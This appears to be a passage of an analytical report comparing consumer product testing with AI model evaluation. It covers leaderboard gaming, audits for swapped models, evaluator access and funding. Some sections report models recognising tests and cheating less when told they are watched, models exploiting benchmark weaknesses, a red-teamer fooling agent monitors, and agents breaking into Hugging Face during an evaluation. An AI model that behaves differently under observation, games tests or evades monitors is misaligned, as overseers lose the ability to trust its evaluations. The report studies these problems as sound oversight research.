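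When stars and test scores disagree, either could be wrong. A customer who has used a kettle for a year may have learned things that laboratory tests don't reveal. De Langhe and his co-authors therefore looked at a third measure, the prices of used products, because goods that last and work well should keep more of their value. Stars did not predict these prices, and Consumer Reports' scores did better. This supports the test scores, but they might predict used prices partly because buyers have read them. Simonsohn's auctions showed that bidders follow Consumer Reports even when it is wrong.

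Other researchers disagree about how strong a conclusion the result supports. Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, repeated the comparison and also found a poor match. *Imperfect Progress*, a published reply, calls the conclusions overstated and argues that reviews often greatly improve shoppers' estimates of quality. It adds that only a small minority of shoppers use Consumer Reports. Without reviews, the rest may have to guess quality from price and brand.

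Price also affects star ratings, though researchers disagree about the direction. De Langhe and his co-authors found that expensive products and premium brands got more stars than their test scores justified. CU Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why* (2025) describes six experiments, with products such as power banks and projectors, in which Ying Zeng and her co-authors found that people judged a product more harshly if it cost more. Both findings may be right, because Amazon's customers chose what to buy and those who paid extra for a brand probably liked it already, whereas participants in an experiment may not have. Price doesn't affect a laboratory's measurement of how much power a power bank stores.

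### Do manufacturers improve their products?

In some cases, a poor rating has led a manufacturer to change its product. In 2010 Consumer Reports warned readers not to buy the Lexus GX 460, a large off-road vehicle, because its rear slid outwards on the test track when the driver lifted off the accelerator in a bend. Niedermeyer (2010), in *The Truth About Consumers Digest*, notes that Consumer Reports could find the fault because it tests cars from ordinary dealers. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, stopped selling and building the vehicle, then recalled it to update its stability control software. Tesla also updated its brakes in 2018 after a Consumer Reports test.

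The Dodge Omni is a less clear case. In 1978 Consumer Reports rated this small car "Not Acceptable" because it swerved from side to side after a tester jerked the steering wheel at speed and let go. Its maker, Chrysler, objected that nobody drives like that, but later changed the steering. The change may have made the car safer in an emergency, or it may only have helped the car pass the test.

Such cases can't show how often ratings lead to improvements, because people remember the recalls and forget the bad grades that manufacturers ignored. The best systematic evidence is Rroshi and Weichselbaumer's finding that low-quality products leave the market earlier. That raises the average quality of the remaining products, even if no manufacturer improves anything. But poor products might leave earlier even without tests, because their owners don't buy them again.

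No study seems to have followed a large number of badly graded products and measured whether their makers improved them more than other makers improved theirs. Comparing each product's old grade with its new one would not be enough. If the average grade in a product group is 2.5 and luck accounts for a fifth of the variation between grades, a product that got 4.5 would typically get about 4.1 in a second test, even if its maker had changed nothing. A better study would compare products that just missed a threshold, such as vacuum cleaners graded 4.6, with products that just reached it at 4.5. If the makers of the products graded 4.6 improved their next models more, the published verdict would be the likely reason.

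*Product Testing in Markets for Experience Goods* (Spitzer, Huck and Tyran, 2026) compared laboratory markets with and without a tester, for goods whose quality buyers can't see before they pay. Sellers could not build a reputation, so buyers had reason not to buy at all. When buyers could pay a small fee for an imperfect test result, the market became more efficient, though by less than theory predicted. An expensive test result also helped, although in theory it should have made no difference. This suggests that a tester can be useful even if its fee looks too high. However, participants couldn't get results free from another buyer, as people can when they borrow a neighbour's magazine.

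Manufacturers that design for a test also have reason to favour the properties that count most towards the grade. If sound counts for half of a headphone's grade and durability for 5%, a manufacturer with €2 to spend on each pair has a strong reason to spend it on sound. It may also fund better sound by using a cheaper hinge that the durability test doesn't strain. A high score in a later test could therefore overstate how much a product has improved.

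### Buyers who never read a test

A few well-informed buyers can protect many others. Suppose a company sells 100,000 washing machines a year at a profit of €100 each, and 5% of its customers would switch to a competitor after reading about a fault. The company would lose €500,000 a year, so it has good reason to fix the design if that costs €300,000. The other 95,000 customers then get the better machine even if they never heard of the test. Buyers who don't read tests also benefit when a shop stops selling a bad product or a manufacturer recalls a dangerous one.

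This works only if the manufacturer can't treat readers and non-readers of tests differently. It can't easily sell a faulty washing machine only to non-readers, but it can lower the price and sell the machine to people who look mainly at price. This fits the fall in prices that Rroshi and Weichselbaumer found for poor durables. The test may also raise the price for people who would have bought the winner anyway. So ratings can make some non-readers worse off, and nobody seems to have measured whether non-readers' gains from better products outweigh these losses.

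### Which?'s £550 million

The impact report in which Which? values a year's work at up to £550 million gives amounts for these items:

| Benefit to consumers | £ million |
|---|---|
| Smaller losses from fake reviews and from fees that sellers add late in a purchase | 130 |
| More refunds for victims of bank transfer scams | 100 |
| Losses avoided through a law on fraudulent online content | 30 |
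| Cheaper monthly payments for insurance | 25 |
| Compensation claims made with Which?'s tools | 19 |
| Total | 304 |

Which? does not explain the remaining £246 million or how it calculated any of the amounts. It also gives only an upper figure.

The three largest items, £260 million in all, come from changes to laws and rules that many other people also worked for. An estimate should count only the difference that Which? made, for example by bringing a law forward by a year. If Which? deserves a fifth of the credit for these three, the total in the table falls from £304 million to £96 million. The refunds also mostly shift losses from scam victims to banks, which may recover some of the money from their other customers.

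None of the amounts comes from product ratings. Which? says its advice made about six million purchasing and "life admin" decisions easier, but it does not estimate their value. If they accounted for the whole unexplained £246 million, each would be worth an average of about £41. That is possible for someone who avoids a bad washing machine, but it seems high for an average that includes small purchases.

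Which? could estimate the value of its ratings more directly. It could ask people who are about to buy an appliance which model they have in mind, give a random half of them free access to its reviews, and record what everyone buys. Comparing the prices the two groups paid, and their repairs and satisfaction after a few years, would show what the reviews were worth to those readers.

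## Can AI evaluators buy the same model that ordinary users get?

A rating helps buyers only if the tester examined the same product they will get. Evaluators can buy access to most AI models on sale, but they can't easily tell what they have bought. Unlike a washing machine, which stays in the tester's laboratory, an AI model usually runs on someone else's computers, and the customer sees only its answers.

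API access is paid use of an AI model through a programming interface that the developer or a reseller runs. The evaluator's software sends a text, called a prompt, and receives the model's answer. Most people instead use an app or website such as ChatGPT, which adds other software around the model. Two customers can therefore use a model of the same name and get different results:

| What can differ | Example |
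|---|---|
| Version | The developer puts a newer model behind the same name |
| Hidden instructions | An app adds text that tells the model how to behave |
| Tools | One product searches the web before it answers, another doesn't |
| Filters | Separate software blocks dangerous requests |
| Compression | A reseller stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money |
| Reasoning budget | One product lets the model work on a problem for longer |

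Evaluators sometimes deliberately test a different configuration from the one ordinary users get. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions that cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the safeguards in released models. This is sensible for finding out what a model can do, but doesn't show what a criminal could do with the version on sale. The right configuration also depends on who will use the results, so a magazine advising the public should test the app with its usual settings, while a company building software on a model needs results from the API.

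### Meta's special version of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to Chatbot Arena that it had not released to the public. Visitors to this leaderboard compare two anonymous models' answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned the submitted version for conversation, and it reached second place. The version that the public could download ranked around 32nd when the leaderboard added it. Meta had called the submitted version experimental, but the organisers said the company should have made the customisation clearer, and they changed their rules. Meta's submission was similar to a lawnmower maker tuning a sample before sending it to a tester.

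Developers could also pick the best of many samples. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several variants in private and publish only the best score. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google, and another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories.

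Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could affect a score. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard error of about 10. A company that submitted 27 identical copies and published the best score would typically gain about 20 points by luck.

Real variants differ, so the gain can be larger. Two versions of a bigger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. Part of the gain may be a real improvement, since a company that finds its best variant can then sell it. It is uncertain how much the practice distorts the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

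Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Chatbot Arena's organisers replied that the paper contained factual errors, that they had described their pre-release testing publicly since March 2024, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody could use. People choosing a model don't need those scores, but without them nobody can work out how much luck helped the winner. The organisers could avoid the problem by discarding all votes from private testing and collecting new ones on the version that goes on sale.

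### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model. One answer isn't enough for a buyer to identify a model, because the wording is partly random. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Llama, so the buyer can run the original as the trusted copy.

In their main experiments they used the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages and collected an average of ten continuations of each from both sources. They measured how alike two continuations were by counting the positions where both had the same piece of text. If both sources run the same model, two answers from different sources should be about as alike as two from the same source. The test therefore calculates

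similarity within the trusted sample + similarity within the service's sample − 2 × similarity between the samples.

Suppose pairs of answers from the trusted copy match in 12 of 50 positions on average, pairs from the service also match in 12, and mixed pairs match in 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether chance could explain this, the buyer shuffles the answers to each prompt into two random groups, recalculates the result and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the buyer can conclude that the two sources differ.

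The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. For compressed models and models with a watermark (a hidden pattern that marks text as AI-written), the median power was 77.4%. A harder version of the test, which compared individual characters, still detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of some swaps between Llama models. The test was weak at detecting a mild compression that stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32, which Gao and colleagues treated as acceptable when they audited real services.

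In summer 2024 they audited 31 services that nine companies sold for four Llama models, and 11 failed. With the strict threshold they used, chance alone would typically produce less than one failure. All of Perplexity's services failed, and on one task its version of a small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5, another company's model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

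Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says no audited company saw the results before publication. The researchers released their software, so a rival can repeat the audit.

A failed audit doesn't prove that a service is worse, so a buyer who finds a difference still has to test the service's quality. When the researchers compared services on a programming task, larger differences in answers tended to come with larger differences in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate.

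The method's main limitation is that it needs a trusted copy, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as GPT or Claude. They can compare a reseller's service with the developer's, or this month's answers with last month's, but neither comparison shows whether the developer gave evaluators the same model as everyone else. An evaluator with access before release could save the model's answers, buy the model on the day it goes on sale, and compare the two sets of answers under the same settings.

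### Cheaper audits and harder cases

Sending the same prompt ten times can alert a dishonest service to an audit. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor ranks this answer among others from a trusted copy of the model, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025), a later paper on verification. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. Auditors rank the answers by the probability that the trusted copy assigns them, so they again need a copy they can run themselves.

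Honest services also differ. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that companies choose their own default instructions, software and temperature (a setting for how randomly a model picks its words), usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares a service against only one configuration may mistake these choices for a swapped model.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often its audit mistook a change in settings for a change of model. The audit flagged a different model in 78% of trials and a small change of temperature in only 8%, but it also flagged a change in the same model's reasoning budget in 61%. That last result is a false alarm for someone looking for fraud, but it is useful to an evaluator because a model that reasons less may do worse than the one in the published test.

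A reseller can also swap the model for only some requests. If it sends one request in 20 to a cheaper model, only about 12 of 250 test answers come from that model, and an audit will probably miss them. If the cheaper model scores 20 points lower, the average grade falls by only one point. But in a safety test, where one dangerous answer in a thousand may matter, a few answers from the wrong model could change the verdict.

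*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which covers 16 models from ten families, tries to detect swapped answers and estimate their share. But *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that audits based only on a model's output are often not very robust against realistic substitutions. Buying directly from the developer prevents cheating by resellers, but makes it harder to stay anonymous.

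### Can an evaluator stay anonymous?

An AI developer knows far more about its customers than a shop does. It has their account and payment details, and every prompt arrives on its own servers or a partner's. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models through the API. An evaluator's employee can still open an account in their own name, much as Consumer Reports' secret shoppers buy appliances, but an account that sends thousands of exam questions in an hour doesn't look like an ordinary customer's.

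An evaluator's prompts can also help the developer. According to Singh and colleagues, a company that serves its own model to Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt that visitors send it. When they trained a model on data from the leaderboard, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Developers may promise not to train on customers' prompts, but an evaluator can't check whether they keep that promise. It can protect itself by keeping some questions for later and replacing those it has used.

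An evaluator worried about special treatment could buy the model twice, once under its own name and once through an account that the developer can't connect to it. It would send both accounts the same prompts with the same settings, then use Gao and colleagues' test to compare the answers. If the developer gave known evaluators a better version, the two sets of answers should differ. The evaluator wouldn't need a trusted copy of the model, because it would only be checking whether both accounts get the same product.

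Terms of service restrict some tests more than others. Developers commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards or to use a model's answers to build a competing one. Asking a model about pensions breaks neither rule, but testing whether it will help write malicious software may count as bypassing safeguards. The developer's filters can't easily distinguish a tester from a criminal, so the developer may suspend the account in the middle of a test, whereas a washing machine maker can't take back a machine that a testing organisation has bought.

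A contract could also forbid the customer to publish results. Some database companies have long barred customers from publishing speed comparisons without permission. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop individuals from reviewing a product. It is less clear how far this would protect an organisation that buys API access, and the act doesn't oblige a developer to keep a critic as a customer.

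Evaluators that rely on a developer's cooperation may have to accept tighter restrictions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed an internal Anthropic report for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. But if a developer vetoes a review under such terms, readers may never learn it existed. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. An evaluator that buys a model on the open market doesn't need the developer's approval, unless the terms of sale require it.

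In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers proposed a "safe harbour" for people who test AI in good faith. Developers would promise not to sue testers or suspend their accounts if the testers followed rules such as reporting dangerous faults responsibly. Many software companies already make similar promises to security researchers. A promise to everyone who claims to be a tester would also protect criminals, so somebody has to decide who qualifies. If the developer decides, it can favour friendly evaluators, and if testers have to register with it, they lose their anonymity. An independent body could instead keep the register and vouch for a tester only after the developer had suspended the tester's account.

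### When the model recognises the test

Buying anonymously hides the evaluator from the developer, but the model may still recognise the test from the prompt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 96% of cases one pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider problem, in which several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

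A model can consider this possibility and still behave as usual, so 96% is not the share of misleading results. But an evaluator that sees only the answers may not notice when a model recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes AISI's earlier tests of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator relying on these disclosures would have missed nearly all these cases.

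Anthropic can look inside its models for further evidence. In its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimates how the model's behaviour changed. A model might behave better when it suspects a test, or just differently. API customers can't examine a closed model's internals, so they have to infer the effect from experiments.

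One such experiment adds an obvious sign of a test and measures what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell much less, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, and a model told that it is being tested may not behave like one that works it out for itself.

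Fable 5.2 also cheated on only about 10% of runs across a set of such tasks, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming benchmark that contained no deliberate trap. Its good result on the traps may therefore partly reflect its ability to recognise them.

By renaming a phone benchmark, Ars Technica did the reverse and removed a sign that the phone was being tested. AI evaluators can do the same by rewording well-known questions, mixing test prompts with everyday ones and using requests from real users who have agreed to share them. Disguising a test is easy if the question is which bank account to open, but much harder if the test imitates a rare emergency, such as an AI agent finding passwords that would let it escape its restrictions. An artificial emergency may look suspicious however carefully the evaluator writes it.

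### How consumer organisations test chatbots

Which? already tests AI much as an ordinary person would use it. Its article *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* describes a test in September 2025 in which researchers asked six tools 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. They used a British internet address and a clean browser each time, on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that they could reset between runs. This prevented earlier questions from influencing later answers. Experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included warning users to seek professional advice.

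Perplexity scored 71%, Google's AI Overviews 70%, Gemini 69%, Copilot 68%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%. One question was about how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The limit was £20,000, and the mistake was deliberate, but ChatGPT and Copilot did not point it out.

The top four tools scored within three points of one another, so their order means little. If a tool's marks typically varied by 15 points from one question to the next, the standard error would be about 2.4 points for a 40-question average and at most about 3.4 points for the difference between two tools. Meta AI was nine points behind ChatGPT, a much larger gap. AI Overviews appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions, and Which? adjusted its score in proportion. That adjustment is fair only if the other 12 questions were about as difficult as those 28.

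In 2026 Which? put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five AI tools. Gemini came first with 68%, followed by Copilot with 66% and AI Overviews with 63%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity got 60% each. Perplexity had come first in an earlier test and was now joint last, but both the questions and the tools had changed, so this doesn't show that it got worse.

Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample and that it had not seen the searches or the answers. Both objections are reasonable. Under the same assumption about marks, the difference between two tools' scores would have a standard error of up to 5.5 points, and only eight points separated first place from last. Which? could also send each developer its own product's answers before publication, as Stiftung Warentest sends manufacturers their measured values.

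OpenAI said its own runs with ChatGPT's search tool switched on had produced different results. This resembles the dispute over Apple's laptops, where the result also depended on a browser setting. Which? advised readers in 2025 that web search is often off by default, and a test of a free app should use the default settings, which most people leave unchanged. But it would help to publish those settings and run the test with search on and off, since a reader who learned that search improved the answers could switch it on.

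Stiftung Warentest described typical symptoms of illness to five chatbots. ChatGPT did best, but Kurier's *ChatGPT als Arzt?* (2026) reports that people should not rely on the answers. Consumer Reports tried three AI tools for choosing a car. All three mixed up model years, ChatGPT sometimes showed pictures of the wrong vehicle, and Claude ranked unreliable cars ahead of more reliable ones. This was a journalist's trial, not a graded comparative test, but it revealed mistakes that a car buyer could easily miss.

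The largest of these consumer tests seems to be one for the Swiss television programme *Kassensturz*, in which a university of applied sciences gave ten chatbots 331 tasks. Microsoft (2025) publicised Copilot's overall rating of "Good", so AI companies, like appliance makers, already use favourable results to promote their products.

News organisations run similar tests. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that NPR wrote with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The questions concerned false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some AI summaries in search engines deserved more caution. A model is less likely to have seen the questions and their answers in training if the stories are recent. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* summarises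 an earlier study by 22 public broadcasters, in which AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases.

Which?'s 2025 test produced 228 answers, one for each question each tool answered. A single answer matches the experience of someone who asks once, but it can't show how often the tool would answer differently. Asking each question five times would have produced 1,140 answers. The extra answers would cost little, but experts would have to mark them all. Which? could limit that work by repeating only the questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

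## What can AI evaluators not buy, and who would pay them?

Which? could test chatbots with nothing but a browser, because it wanted to know what advice the public gets. An evaluator that wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, or how it behaves inside the company that built it, needs things that developers don't sell:

| What no customer can buy | What an evaluator could check with it |
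|---|---|
| A model before release, or one that only the developer's staff use | Dangers that arise during development |
| A version without safety filters | What the model could do for someone who gets past the filters |
| A closed model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and activations (the values it calculates while writing an answer) | Whether the model recognises a test without mentioning it |
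| The training data | Whether the model has already seen the test questions |
| Records of the developer's own use | How the model behaves in real work, and whether staff notice when it misbehaves |

Developers can stop selling new models at any time. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). During such a pause, customers can test only older models.

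Tests of a finished product also miss some dangers that arise during development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught this behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development.

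Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that cybersecurity evaluators get models with reduced safeguards because filters can hide what a model can do. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its filters block 95% of attempts. A customer would measure a 3% success rate, but a criminal who bypassed the filters or stole the model would succeed 60% of the time.

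METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment that required access to a developer's own systems. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, and current models do much of their planning in writing.

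### From answers to employee-like access

In 2024 researchers disagreed about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access, where the auditor sees only a model's outputs, as the minimum. Black-box access provides evidence about the actual system, works whatever the model's internal design, and lets auditors easily repeat their questions.

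*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need more than the ability to send a model prompts and read its answers. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, and so find weaknesses much faster than by guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability returns. If it does, the model had learned to refuse but had not lost the ability. Documents about training and the developer's own tests help the auditor decide where to look. Deeper access makes leaks more likely, so the paper proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards.

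Two years later the discussion had moved to evaluators who work inside the company. In September 2026 the research centre GovAI published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by a group that includes Stephen Casper. The group recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. It also expects this arrangement to improve security, because the evaluators use the developer's systems and don't have to take sensitive material elsewhere.

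Downloadable weights solve part of the problem. Anyone with enough computing power can read the model's activations, remove its safeguards and repeat a test years later, and the developer can't take the weights back. But developers often withhold the training data, and the download doesn't include records of how the company's staff used the model.

### Who sets the terms?

Early pre-release access was brief and informal. In 2024, Google gave outside groups API access to one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for a number of weeks and let them turn the filters down or off, according to a passage quoted in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. METR described its first work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, asked people not to regard either model as audited.

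The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, but it has obtained models through voluntary agreements with developers, so its access can differ between companies. When it tested three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5, it could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5, which makes a comparison less fair.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the categories include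 customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

Redactions can still leave readers with little to check. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

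METR was still able to disagree with Anthropic in public. It accepted that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. SE Gyges objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes. Gyges also thinks METR is understaffed and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its public disagreement suggests that these ties don't dictate its conclusions, but Anthropic can still revoke its access.

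Even unlimited access wouldn't give evaluators an agreed way to measure the danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute, and a model may have learned in training to do well on the tests. Cotra works at METR and so has an interest in the field's success. Apollo Research suggests in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators should build their assessments around specific safety claims by the developer. That would give them something definite to check, though it might differ from company to company.

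### Where the money comes from

METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Under an earlier policy, which Barnes described in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR was open to donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as such donations made up less than half of its funding.

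Developers give METR "significant free tokens", which let it run their models without paying. These tokens are the closest equivalent to a product sample supplied by a manufacturer. If a developer withdrew them, METR would have to find money for its tests or run fewer of them, even if it could still pay for access to the same model.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, depends heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three 2026 grants, totalling $26.1 million, from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation. One grant, for $600,000, is a computing budget, so Epoch can pay for at least some of its own model use. Donors can also have links to the companies that evaluators test. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main backer, was an early investor in Anthropic.

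Government money funds the UK AI Security Institute, which supports METR. METR also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Public money keeps the tested companies from setting the evaluator's budget, but a new government may have other priorities, or may not want to embarrass a company building data centres in the country.

The company behind the leaderboard LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, raised $100 million from investors in 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026. It sells evaluation services to AI developers, including companies whose models appear in its public ranking, and its investors will want those sales to grow. Like a consumer tester that sells rating licences, it has reasons both to keep the ranking trustworthy and to keep its customers happy.

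Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of models, comes closest to a consumer tester. It sells subscriptions to companies that use AI, but also sells private tests to companies that build it. Its founders have said that nobody can pay for a place in the public rankings, and that they run some tests through accounts that developers can't trace to the company.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Raising $5 million from ordinary readers would take about 96,000 members at Consumer Reports' average revenue of $52 per member. A guide to which chatbot gives the best tax advice seems like it could possibly attract that many, but a report on whether AI agents could escape their developer's control is much less likely to. Everyone benefits from that warning whether or not they subscribe, and readers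 can't avoid the danger by choosing another product.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. That averages at least $200 million a year from each company, 40 times what METR sought for one line of work. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. That will be hard to ensure if the company's money pays for their growth.

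### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test from Epoch AI. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the test's development and had apparently told Epoch to keep this secret until the day of the announcement. An Epoch contractor then complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier.

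OpenAI also had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. If a model had memorised the answers to one problem in ten, it would need to solve only about 17% of the others to score 25%. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and an employee said the company had not used them to guide o3's development. Epoch was preparing a separate set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, but had not finished it when the dispute began.

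Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, after it went on sale, and measured about 10%. OpenAI may have used more computing power to get its higher score. The two tests also used different selections of problems, and the public version was not the same model OpenAI had tested, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch's score was still the better guide for customers, because it came from the model they could buy.

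In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI promises to disclose from the outset, to contributors and the public, any industry funding and access to data. Such disclosure would have let readers treat the first result with more caution, but they still couldn't have checked it themselves.

### What does one evaluation cost?

Developers charge for API access by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. In February 2026 Anthropic's list price for Opus 4.6 was $5 per million tokens that the model read and $25 per million that it wrote. The cost of running a test is

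tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token.

If Which? asked this model each of its 40 consumer questions five times, and each answer was 1,500 tokens long, the 300,000 tokens of output would cost $7.50. Experts would need about 33 hours to mark the 200 answers at ten minutes each.

Tests of AI agents use many more tokens, because an agent typically rereads its earlier work at each step. Suppose an evaluator sets 100 tasks and allows five attempts at each, and that the agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 in an average attempt. Each attempt costs $10 for reading and $2.50 for writing, so the whole test costs $6,250 per model, or $62,500 for ten models. That is similar to the average of just under €55,000 that Stiftung Warentest spends on a product test, which also covers several competitors. Unlike an AI evaluator, the foundation can recover some of the money by auctioning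 some of the products afterwards.

Epoch's $600,000 computing budget would cover 96 such tests, each of one model. The $5 million that METR sought for one line of work would cover 800, which suggests that staff account for much of the cost of its assessments. An evaluator with a few million dollars could therefore pay for tests of this size itself and refuse free tokens. Tasks that take an agent days could cost far more, and evaluators could not buy an unreleased model on any budget.

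### Annual audits in Illinois

A law can give an auditor access that no evaluator can buy. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train (Cooley, 2026). California and New York require only that developers describe how they use outside evaluators, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

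Illinois law requires that the auditor get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, Wilson Sonsini reports. The public may see much less. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit reports, though the developer must keep each one for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

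The audit is also narrower than a product test. The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law, followed its own safety framework and set up internal controls that work, possibly without ever running the model. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it carefully, just as a washing machine maker could follow its quality manual and still build a bad machine.

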